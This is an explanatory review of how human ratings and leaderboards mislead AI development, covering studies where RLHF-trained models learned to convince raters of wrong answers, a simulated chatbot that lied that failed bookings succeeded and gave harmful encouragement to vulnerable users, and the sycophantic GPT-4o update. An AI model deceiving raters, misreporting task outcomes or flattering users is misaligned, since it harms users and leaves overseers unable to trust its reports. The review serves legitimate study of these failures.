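For each task, raters judged the model's answers to 250 questions from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version wrote each answer. They had three minutes per reading question, with the full passage in front of them, and ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests.

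| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena-based reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases, and with the Arena-based reward Wen and colleagues found that it fell by 1.8 points.

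The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so they show that wrong answers became more convincing. They come from roughly 100 questions per case, so their exact size is uncertain. But most raters made more errors after RLHF than before (between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the reward).

The raters found the reading task hard even before the model was trained. They were wrong about 42% of the time on questions with two options, where random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Training the model with the task-specific reward raised their error rate to 58.5%, worse than chance. Part of this error rate comes from the scoring, which counted "not sure" as rejecting the answer even when the answer was right.

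The raters put at least as much effort into evaluating the trained model's output as the earlier version's. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

### Why the wrong answers convinced people

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. The original's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained version's seemed to support its answer. The original also contradicted itself, in one case arguing for one option and then switching to the other. The trained version argued more consistently, and its logical errors were harder to spot.

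In programming, the trained model's faulty programs often passed all three to five tests that a rater had written, while the original model's typically failed the first test. The trained model's faulty programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for, and they were harder to read. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's program passed only 26.8%. The rater rejected the original model's program, which had a clear structure but failed the rater's first test, and approved the trained model's program.

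Some of these changes, such as more consistent arguments and fewer careless mistakes, would improve a correct answer. But raters relied on inconsistencies and careless mistakes to spot wrong answers.

When Wen and colleagues trained models on the gold labels instead, accuracy improved, but raters' approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, training rewarded models only for choosing the right option, so their arguments stayed unconvincing and often left raters unsure. Raters can therefore miss a real improvement, as well as perceive one that did not happen.

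Developers might not notice the problem by reading a few answers, since the answers can fool them in the same way. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write vulnerable code, but did little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

The experiment doesn't show how much hurried rating contributed. The time limits never varied within a task, and they applied only to the people who judged the finished models, not to those whose ratings trained the reward models.

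### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the work, and they reproduced the pattern with the Arena-based reward, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

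A possible reason is that the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model in training, although the stories average about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from them. A model that guessed on those questions and answered all the others correctly would be right only about 57% of the time. The starting model already scored about 52%, so it had little room to improve.

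The reward model was in a worse position because it never received the story. It scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so it could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones, and nothing made right answers score highest.

Chandna and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in the programming task. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suspect this encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to read.

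They then repeated the reading experiment with the Arena-based reward and several changes. They gave the whole story to both the model in training and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take in much longer texts, and asked it to reason before choosing an answer. They also changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it ended at about 50%.

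This is strong evidence that the original result doesn't hold for RLHF in general. When the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it, training made the model right more often.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up test implies that the choice of model or instructions must also have mattered. They removed the text again while keeping the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the earlier pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return.

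The new instructions may have mattered a good deal, because they told the reward model to distrust any quotation not marked as an exact match for the story. This is a sensible safeguard, but it goes beyond fixing a bug. It counters the trick that the original model had learned, and ordinary raters usually have no such help.

The re-examination also covers only one of the three cases, partly because each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days. It included no human raters, so we don't know whether the corrected model's remaining mistakes were more convincing than those it made before training. Higher accuracy doesn't rule this out. In the example at the start of this section, the lightest training raised accuracy from 50% to 78.5% but also raised the false positive rate from 27% to 89%.

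### The reply, and what survives

The LessWrong version of the critique, from December 2025, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they deliberately used flawed reward models to study what happens when supervision is poor. They did not tell the models to deceive people, train them on examples of deception or explicitly reward it. In their view, using a reward that a model can exploit isn't the same as intending the model to exploit it.

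They left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate a rater who has no time to check a long article. They argue that this is realistic because popular training software often shortens long texts, and companies with less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic may still have this problem.

The point about intent seems fair, but the defence of realism is weaker. Even a hurried rater can search the article for one quotation, as Wen and colleagues' raters could, whereas the reward model could not check anything. Developers also have a strong incentive to fix a system that hides the text needed to answer a question, because fixing it makes the model more useful.

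Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper never mentions these choices. That is not quite right about the reward model, because an appendix table lists its inputs and the story isn't among them. But the paper presents the method as a standard RLHF pipeline, and few readers would have inferred from one line in a table that the reward model wasn't given the story.

Raters had the full passage and were paid to be accurate, yet they accepted more wrong answers from the trained models than from the originals. The missing text affects the explanation for this result, but the human measurements are still valid. They show that a model can learn to convince people by training against an automatic reward, without ever observing those people.

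The programming result is also more reliable than the reading results. About two thirds of the problem descriptions were complete, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the cuts to the rest accounted for most of the effect. The result is good evidence that training against shallow checks produces programs that pass similar checks made by people. But the reward came from two easy tests rather than a reward model trained on ratings, so it is weaker evidence about preference ratings.

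The experiment no longer supports an estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. An increase of 24 percentage points in the false positive rate may be typical of tasks where neither the model nor the source of its reward can check the facts. For example, a voter who compares two answers about an obscure historical event without looking anything up is in much the same position as the reward model without the story. But nobody knows what share of real training data comes from judgments like that.

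No replication with human raters appears to have been published. The closest recent evidence is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which used a reward model to make chatbots more persuasive on political issues. This raised persuasiveness by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Persuasion was the goal, so the study doesn't show that ordinary ratings have the same effect. It does suggest that optimising for an effect on people can reduce accuracy somewhat when nothing in the reward protects it.

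### Paid raters and users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has happened in real products, but they attribute it to feedback from users, which differs from the ratings of paid annotators.

A paid rater usually follows the developer's instructions when judging a conversation, and the model has no information about that rater. A user judges a reply to their own question, often with a single click on thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A chatbot with memory of earlier conversations may have a lot of information about that user's hopes and weaknesses, so it can adapt its flattery to them, while a model trained on paid ratings can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

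Arena's voters are somewhere in between. They write their own prompts, so an answer can flatter them or agree with their opinions, but the models have no information about them beyond the current conversation.

Developers value user feedback because it is free, arrives continuously, and reflects what customers like, but users often rate a response before they can discover an error in it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025). (Carroll also co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues.) They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot already trained for safety, and used other language models to play the users and give feedback. Over several rounds, they trained the chatbot to produce more of the replies that the simulated users liked best and fewer of those they liked least.

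In one scenario, users asked the chatbot to book something, but the booking system returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A real user would discover the lie eventually, but the chatbot would already have received the good rating.

In other scenarios, the chatbot learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme, and to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drug use. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the original chatbot had almost always behaved well.

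Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy-like scenario so that 98% of the simulated users gave good ratings for good advice and only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot's notes on each user contained clues about which kind of person it was talking to, and it learned to give harmful encouragement to the vulnerable 2% and appropriate advice to everyone else.

Average approval would hardly reveal this. If harmful encouragement raised approval among the vulnerable users by 50 percentage points, overall approval would rise by only one point. A random check of 100 conversations would include about two vulnerable users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed little or no change in many of the trained models.

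Adding conventional safety data to the training did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the total, but it improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Using an LLM judge to filter out harmful conversations often helped more. In the booking scenario, however, the chatbot trained on filtered data stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

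This study is limited because the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. It shows what a chatbot can learn if some people give such feedback, but not how many people do. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough, which seems right when the chatbot can recognise its members. In some scenarios with subtler clues, the models had a little more trouble telling the two groups apart.

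### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

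The update added a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI had good reason to use them, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

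The usual evaluations did not catch the problem. Results looked good in OpenAI's automatic tests and in its A/B tests, which compare the ratings and behavior of users who receive the new model with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company chose to trust the users' positive reaction over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

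Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a later report based on OpenAI employees' accounts, says that the company tested several versions of the update. Users preferred one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it each day. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the same investigation, says that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

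This is the clearest real-world case of a model that looked better on human feedback but was worse by its developer's own standards. A small group of testers who knew what to look for judged the model correctly, while feedback from a much larger number of users favored it. Collecting more thumbs-up clicks would not have helped, because the users really did like the replies.

It is less clear how much of the sycophancy came from training on those clicks. OpenAI changed several things at once, including the data and how the model used its memory of past conversations, and has not published an experiment that separates their effects. There were also signs of trouble before the update. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times report carried by The Star, dates one of the first to March, when OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people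 who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

Whether the flattering version was worse is also partly a matter of judgment. There is no gold label for how warm a chatbot should be, and some users may have sincerely preferred that version. The case against it is strongest where the model encouraged impulsive actions or reinforced false beliefs, since the users themselves might later regret having approved of those replies. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over concerns like those its testers raised, even when the A/B tests look good.

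## How have rater errors distorted comparisons between models?

Ratings have also misled people about how different developers' models compare, though raters weren't always at fault. A leaderboard can be wrong even if every voter judges perfectly, for instance when a developer enters a different model from the one it releases.

### The imitation models of 2023

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models to copy ChatGPT, and many reported that the copies nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined how good such copies really were. They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's open model LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on tens of thousands of ChatGPT's answers, many of which users had posted online.

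About 70 Mechanical Turk workers compared answers from ChatGPT with answers from models trained to imitate it, on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers then gave the models tests with known answers, including Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about Wikipedia topics. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style, but they did worse on Natural Questions than the models they had started from.

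| | LLaMA before imitation | After imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions score, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 31 |
| Natural Questions score, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 31 |
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

(The 83% is how often a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt also used a list.) Imitation did not improve scores on tests of academic knowledge and programming either.

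In one example, the prompt asked how actor-critic, a machine-learning method, improves on an older method called REINFORCE. Both ChatGPT and the copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the copy's was completely inaccurate. Only a rater who knew the subject, or took the time to look it up, could have seen which answer was correct.

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers without expertise or much time can easily miss such errors. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how often it happened, because the researchers had no gold labels for the 255 prompts. The benchmarks used different questions from these prompts, and a small model can write a good packing list while knowing fewer facts than ChatGPT, so many of the workers' verdicts may have been right. The researchers had also removed programming prompts, which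 crowdworkers can't judge reliably, so the copies weren't rated on a subject in which they were weak.

The copies also followed instructions much better than the original models, so the quality the workers saw was real. The larger mistake was to infer from a good win rate on everyday prompts that the copies had nearly all of ChatGPT's abilities. These models are long obsolete, so the 70% figure doesn't show how small models compare with large ones today.

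### How Arena turns votes into scores

Chatbot Arena later became LMArena and is now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* explains that voters can also mark both answers as bad, and that the site chooses which two models are compared. A plain win rate would be unfair to models that faced stronger opponents, so the site fits the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes at once, which makes a win over a strong model count for more.

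It then rescales the scores so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On this scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its contests with the lower-ranked model, and one with a ten-point lead should win 51.4%. Many places on the leaderboard therefore depend on very small differences in win rate.

In 2024, users wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high while Anthropic's Claude models ranked so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, suspected that style was part of the answer and added it to the formula:

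P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B + g × z)))

Here z is the length of A's answer minus the length of B's, divided by the total length of both, so 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. The weight g shows how much length affects votes, and the regression estimates it together with the models' scores. Three similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists.

The regression can separate the effect of length from the effect of the model because the same model's answers are sometimes longer than its opponent's and sometimes shorter. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the regression attributes that advantage to length. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds, and the extra length of A's answers accounts for 0.30 of it. A's adjusted lead is 0.11, so A should win only about 53% of the time when the answers are equally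 long.

This changed the ranking considerably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect, followed by formatting.

The shifts don't prove that the original votes were mistakes. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the analysis is observational, and length can correlate with quality, so the adjustment may take away credit that a model deserved. The adjusted ranking estimates which model people would prefer if the answers had the same length and formatting, which is useful but doesn't measure correctness.

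Besides length and formatting, style includes emojis and emotional tone, which LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added to the method after newer models had become noticeably more expressive. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, and compares the adjusted rankings with outside leaderboards. This comparison is sensible, since researchers shouldn't assume that removing the effect of style brings a ranking closer to the models' real abilities.

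### The Llama 4 that voters liked

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", in an announcement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the label, many users assumed it was the model they could download, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

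LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this model "to optimize for human preference", and LMArena tightened its rules. The standard version came 32nd when the site tested it.

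The most serious fault was Meta's. It used voters' judgments of one model to promote the release of another, which even perfect raters couldn't have prevented.

It is harder to say whether voters overrated the experimental version. LMArena's style adjustment lowered it only from second to fifth, still far above the other version's 32nd place, so length and formatting seem to explain only part of the difference between the two. The rest may have come from tone and emojis, which the adjustment did not cover, or from better answers. Only gold labels could show whether the experimental version's style led voters to overlook factual errors.

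Ranks can also exaggerate the gap between models. The Decoder notes that score differences were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same leaderboard.

### Private tests and published scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared later the same month and examined about two million contests between 243 models. Several of its researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. The paper found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they discarded.

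A developer who tests many variants and publishes the best score benefits from luck. The researchers demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The researchers also simulated the practice, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers chose to include. It estimated the real gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would fade as new votes arrived. It also pointed out that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margin of error.

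Luck alone would produce an advantage of about the size Arena estimates. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high on average. Fresh votes would remove this advantage. But variants usually differ, and a developer can also gain by picking the one that voters truly like best, an advantage that more votes would not remove.

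Arena regards private testing as a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model. That is true if voters' preferences are sound, but if voters are too easily impressed by confident or flattering answers, choosing the variant they rate highest out of 27 will favor those answers, as training on ratings does. Private testing can therefore give existing rater errors more influence over which model a developer releases.

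The paper's other complaints have even less to do with how well people vote. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) shared 29.7%. The site had also stopped showing 205 models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

Arena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It promised to mark retired models more clearly. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena would also label the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

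The scoring formula is also flawed, because it assumes that a single score can describe each model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that Arena votes don't fit this assumption when two models give similar answers. Careful voters could produce the same pattern, so better voters wouldn't necessarily fix the problem.

### Arena in late 2026

Arena sells evaluations to AI developers, so some of its customers have a stake in its rankings. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its paid evaluations had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). The customers' stake is a reason to scrutinize the rankings, though not evidence that they are wrong.

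The site still ranks models by public votes, but it also uses other evidence. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records the June launch of a ranking for AI agents that tracks what users do, such as downloading a file or asking the model to try again. In October the site added an Alignment Index, based on how often agents act without authorisation, attribute something to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. These measures could catch failures that a voter comparing two polished answers would miss.

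The changelog also documents two biases in votes that Arena began counting in May 2026. These votes come from ordinary conversations with one model, which the site sometimes turns into a comparison of two models. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Favoring the left is an error, since an answer's position has nothing to do with its quality, but favoring the same company may partly reflect a reasonable wish for continuity. Arena now corrects for both biases by adding variables to the regression, as it does for style.

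Some people on such sites also vote too quickly to have read both answers. *RSI Arena* (2026), a small separate project that ran for four days at a conference and online, rejected these votes. After this and other checks, 1,291 of 1,685 votes remained, or 77%. In a second round, 91% passed. The share could be quite different on a large public site.

#### Expert prompts

In November 2025, LMArena launched a ranking based only on the hardest prompts from expert users. According to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, some models that seemed equal on general prompts were far apart on these:

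| Model | General prompts | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

Grok would be expected to beat Claude 50.7% of the time on general prompts, but to lose to it about 65% of the time on expert prompts. Both rankings already included the style adjustment, so it hadn't removed the difference.

LMArena attributes the gap to experts' higher standards. But expert users also ask harder questions, and Claude may have been better at answering those. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need experts and ordinary voters to judge the same answers. Either way, the general ranking would have misled anyone choosing between the two models for specialist work.

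*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) finds that a ranking based on expert votes from MT-Bench is much more robust to small changes in the data than rankings from crowdsourced sites. Expertise may not be the main reason, because the MT-Bench votes cover six models and the Chatbot Arena votes cover 64. Models swap ranks more easily when more of them have similar scores, as Jha's estimates also suggest.

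*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find answers, not how well models perform in long and consequential tasks. Votes cast after one or two answers do seem unable to measure performance in such tasks. But the claim about persuasiveness goes too far, because it relies on *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which found faults in how Chatbot Arena tests and samples models and did not examine whether persuasive answers had fooled voters.

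### LLM judges learn the same tastes

Because developers choose LLM judges partly for their agreement with human labels, they can end up favoring judges that share the labels' mistakes.

Suppose human labels are right on 80% of a set of comparisons, each with one correct winner. A judge that is always right will agree with the labels only 80% of the time. Another judge agrees with 95% of the correct labels and 80% of the wrong ones. It agrees with 92% of the labels overall (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20), but it is right only 80% of the time. A developer who chose the judge that agreed most with the labels would pick the second one.

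When Gudibande and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their copies of ChatGPT with the original, its ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers', though it favored ChatGPT slightly more. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and LLMs compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that factual errors lowered an answer's rating less than being too short or ungrammatical did. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

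Model judges may make mistakes similar to people's without having learned them from people. Jha found that three model judges agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts, and suggested that developers may have trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences, but could not check this. Judges and crowdworkers may also both rely on surface features, as Bavaresco and colleagues speculated.

LLM judges also make mistakes. When Jha swapped the order of the two answers, the judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of comparisons. When only the required reply format changed, one judge agreed with its earlier verdicts just 47% of the time. Human labels can help expose such faults, so developers should keep checking judges against people. Where a question has a right answer, they should also check judges against gold labels.

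An automated benchmark modeled on a leaderboard can share its weaknesses. ArenaHard uses an LLM judge to score answers to 500 prompts in the style of Arena's. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's results and Arena's. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks.

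Arena correctly objected that this experiment involved no human votes, so it doesn't show that the model would have climbed the real leaderboard. Practice on similar prompts may also have improved the answers in ways that users would value. But a developer would have been wrong to take the doubled win rate as a sign of much greater general ability.

### Where ratings and benchmarks agree

Human preferences often agree with tests that have known answers. In the imitation study, models built on a larger version of LLaMA got higher ratings from crowdworkers and better benchmark scores. Adding more imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings, and it improved the benchmark scores little or not at all. So although the crowdworkers overrated the imitation models, they could still tell which kind of change made them better.

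The Llama 4 episode also counts partly in the voters' favor, because LMArena's voters put the standard version, the one Meta actually released, only 32nd. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the model 15th of 101 at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks. The two lists cover different models, so the ranks aren't directly comparable, but neither supports the second place that Meta had advertised.

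The 98.6% correlation with ArenaHard is weaker evidence, because LLM judges may share voters' mistakes. Even if a ranking correlated highly with an independent benchmark, it could still contain serious errors near the top. Suppose the true quality of all models has a standard deviation of 100 Arena points, and voters' shared mistakes shift the models' scores with a standard deviation of 20. The correlation between true quality and score would be 0.98 across all models, but only 0.60 among ten leading models whose true quality has a standard deviation of 15.

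With shifts of that size, two models that are truly ten points apart would appear in the wrong order about 36% of the time, however many votes they received. Two models 100 points apart would almost never swap. Arena now shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly have, but it calculates these ranges from the scores' confidence intervals, which account for the limited number of votes but not for mistakes that voters share.

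Large differences between models, such as those between successive generations, are fairly safe from rater error. The order of the top few models is much less certain, especially for specialist questions that most voters can't check. A higher win rate is also weak evidence of greater ability when a new version differs from the old one mainly in tone, length or formatting, because voters notice those changes most easily.

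## What makes human judgement more reliable, and at what cost?

The best remedy for unreliable ratings depends on why they are unreliable. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 papers on data annotation (labeling data for AI) and interviewed ten people who had done it. They distinguish five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. A more careful rater will make fewer errors, but can't do much about an ambiguous instruction or a question that nobody could answer from the material provided.

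### Screening raters

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tested careful screening of workers on Mechanical Turk. They admitted only US workers with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. The 200 applicants read definitions and examples, then completed three tasks, each with six yes-or-no questions about a summary, such as whether everything in it came from the article. One task contained an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the questions and pick particular answers. Despite their excellent records, almost a third of the applicants (62) failed it.

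Only 26 applicants made at most one mistake when their answers were compared with the researchers' own. These 26 could go on to a second stage, which took about an hour and involved rating 40 more summaries, and 12 finished it. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each worker kept.

The researchers then set a new task of scoring how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Eight of the 12 completed it. The table compares their agreement with that of other groups.

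| Raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Unscreened workers | 0.080 |
| Unscreened workers, taking the median score of each group of five | 0.188 |
| Unscreened workers whom a statistical model judged competent | 0.380 |
| Workers from CloudResearch, a commercial recruitment service | 0.513 |
| Workers who passed both stages | 0.534 |
| Experts, on a sample of the task | 0.52 |

The screened workers agreed with one another about as well as the experts did. The researchers estimated that screening people first cost $27 per usable rater on this task, compared with $175 for discarding bad ratings afterwards using the statistical model, which rejected most of the people they had paid. Keeping only unscreened workers who had taken long enough to read the material and had done at least three tasks left agreement almost unchanged.

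On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between the screened workers' scores and the experts' was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.61 to 0.65. That range is too wide to tell whether the workers agreed with the experts fairly well or not at all. Zhang and colleagues accept that their method doesn't guarantee correct ratings. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the entrance test had only 18 yes-or-no answers and the second stage selected people for stamina.

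Workers also bore some of the cost. The first stage paid $1, which the researchers estimated was about $2 an hour, and most applicants earned nothing more.

### Asking better questions

A rubric divides a vague question, such as whether an answer is good, into specific criteria. It works best when the criteria describe something a rater can see. In Kumar and colleagues' study of empathy, experts agreed well on whether a supporter had encouraged the other person to say more (kappa 0.69), but less well on whether the supporter had shown understanding (0.43). Long rubrics may not help crowdworkers, though. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research in which crowdworkers doing small tasks tended not to read complex guidelines.

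Raters can also mark individual errors instead of giving one score. A second person can then check each judgement, such as a claim that a sentence contradicts its source, which isn't possible with a score of four out of seven. Freitag and colleagues found that marking errors helped professional translators tell human translations from machine ones. But marking errors takes skill, and in Kasner and colleagues' study, fewer than half of the crowdworkers' annotations were fully correct.

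Another option is to show raters a reference alongside the answer, such as a correct solution or a description of a known mistake. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors comparing written reviews of computer programs agreed more often when they could also see a description of a bug in the program. Someone has to write the reference first, and raters may undervalue a good answer that differs from it.

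OpenAI obtained many of these descriptions by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to explain each bug. Planted errors also make good hidden test items, because the researchers know the right verdict without assembling a panel of experts. They are a much harder test than an attention check, but they may not resemble the mistakes that models make. McAleese and colleagues found their planted bugs more severe and harder to spot than natural ones, although a rater had already caught every natural bug they studied.

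Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewording items and randomizing their order as well as repeating them, since a rater may be consistent until the wording or the order changes. None of these checks would catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive".

Raters can also be allowed to abstain. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the pattern of answers dramatically. OpenAI's contractors could decline to review any program, but they declined only 4%, typically because the task was broken or not in English. But McAleese and colleagues found that reviewers sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library. If raters abstain on the hardest prompts, the win rate describes only the easier ones.

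### Experts with enough time

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on professional work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Experts from the relevant occupation compared unlabeled pieces of work, some by models and some by people, and justified their choices. Each comparison took over an hour on average. An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes, which would cost $86 at the median wage for the occupation. The actual cost was probably higher, because the project recruited unusually experienced experts.

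Even so, two experts agreed only 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's work that had lost to a human's, they preferred GPT-5's version in about 23% of their ratings. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the experts considered style and layout as well as accuracy, and two accountants may reasonably prefer different spreadsheets.

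OpenAI collected nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, with three graders judging each of the model's three attempts. At $86 per comparison, this would cost about $170,000 per model, though graders are probably faster on a task they have already seen.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests answers to medical questions. Physicians decide whether an answer meets a written criterion, such as one about emergency referrals. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 of the project's 262 physicians, usually two per case. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged that answers met the criterion 77% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. The corresponding kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36.

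Stricter selection of physicians would hardly have helped, since removing the votes of the seven whose grading was most unusual reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Better-written cases might help more. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a case was ambiguous or lacked information that someone could have supplied, but no higher than usual when medicine had no clear answer. Borgohain and Mariathas caution that missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

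### Help from AI

A developer can also have a model point out possible flaws and leave the verdict to a person. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked raters to list everything wrong with a summary. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that another person had deliberately hidden. Raters working alone found the hidden flaw 27% of the time. Those who could see eight criticisms written by a model found it 45% of the time and took about as long.

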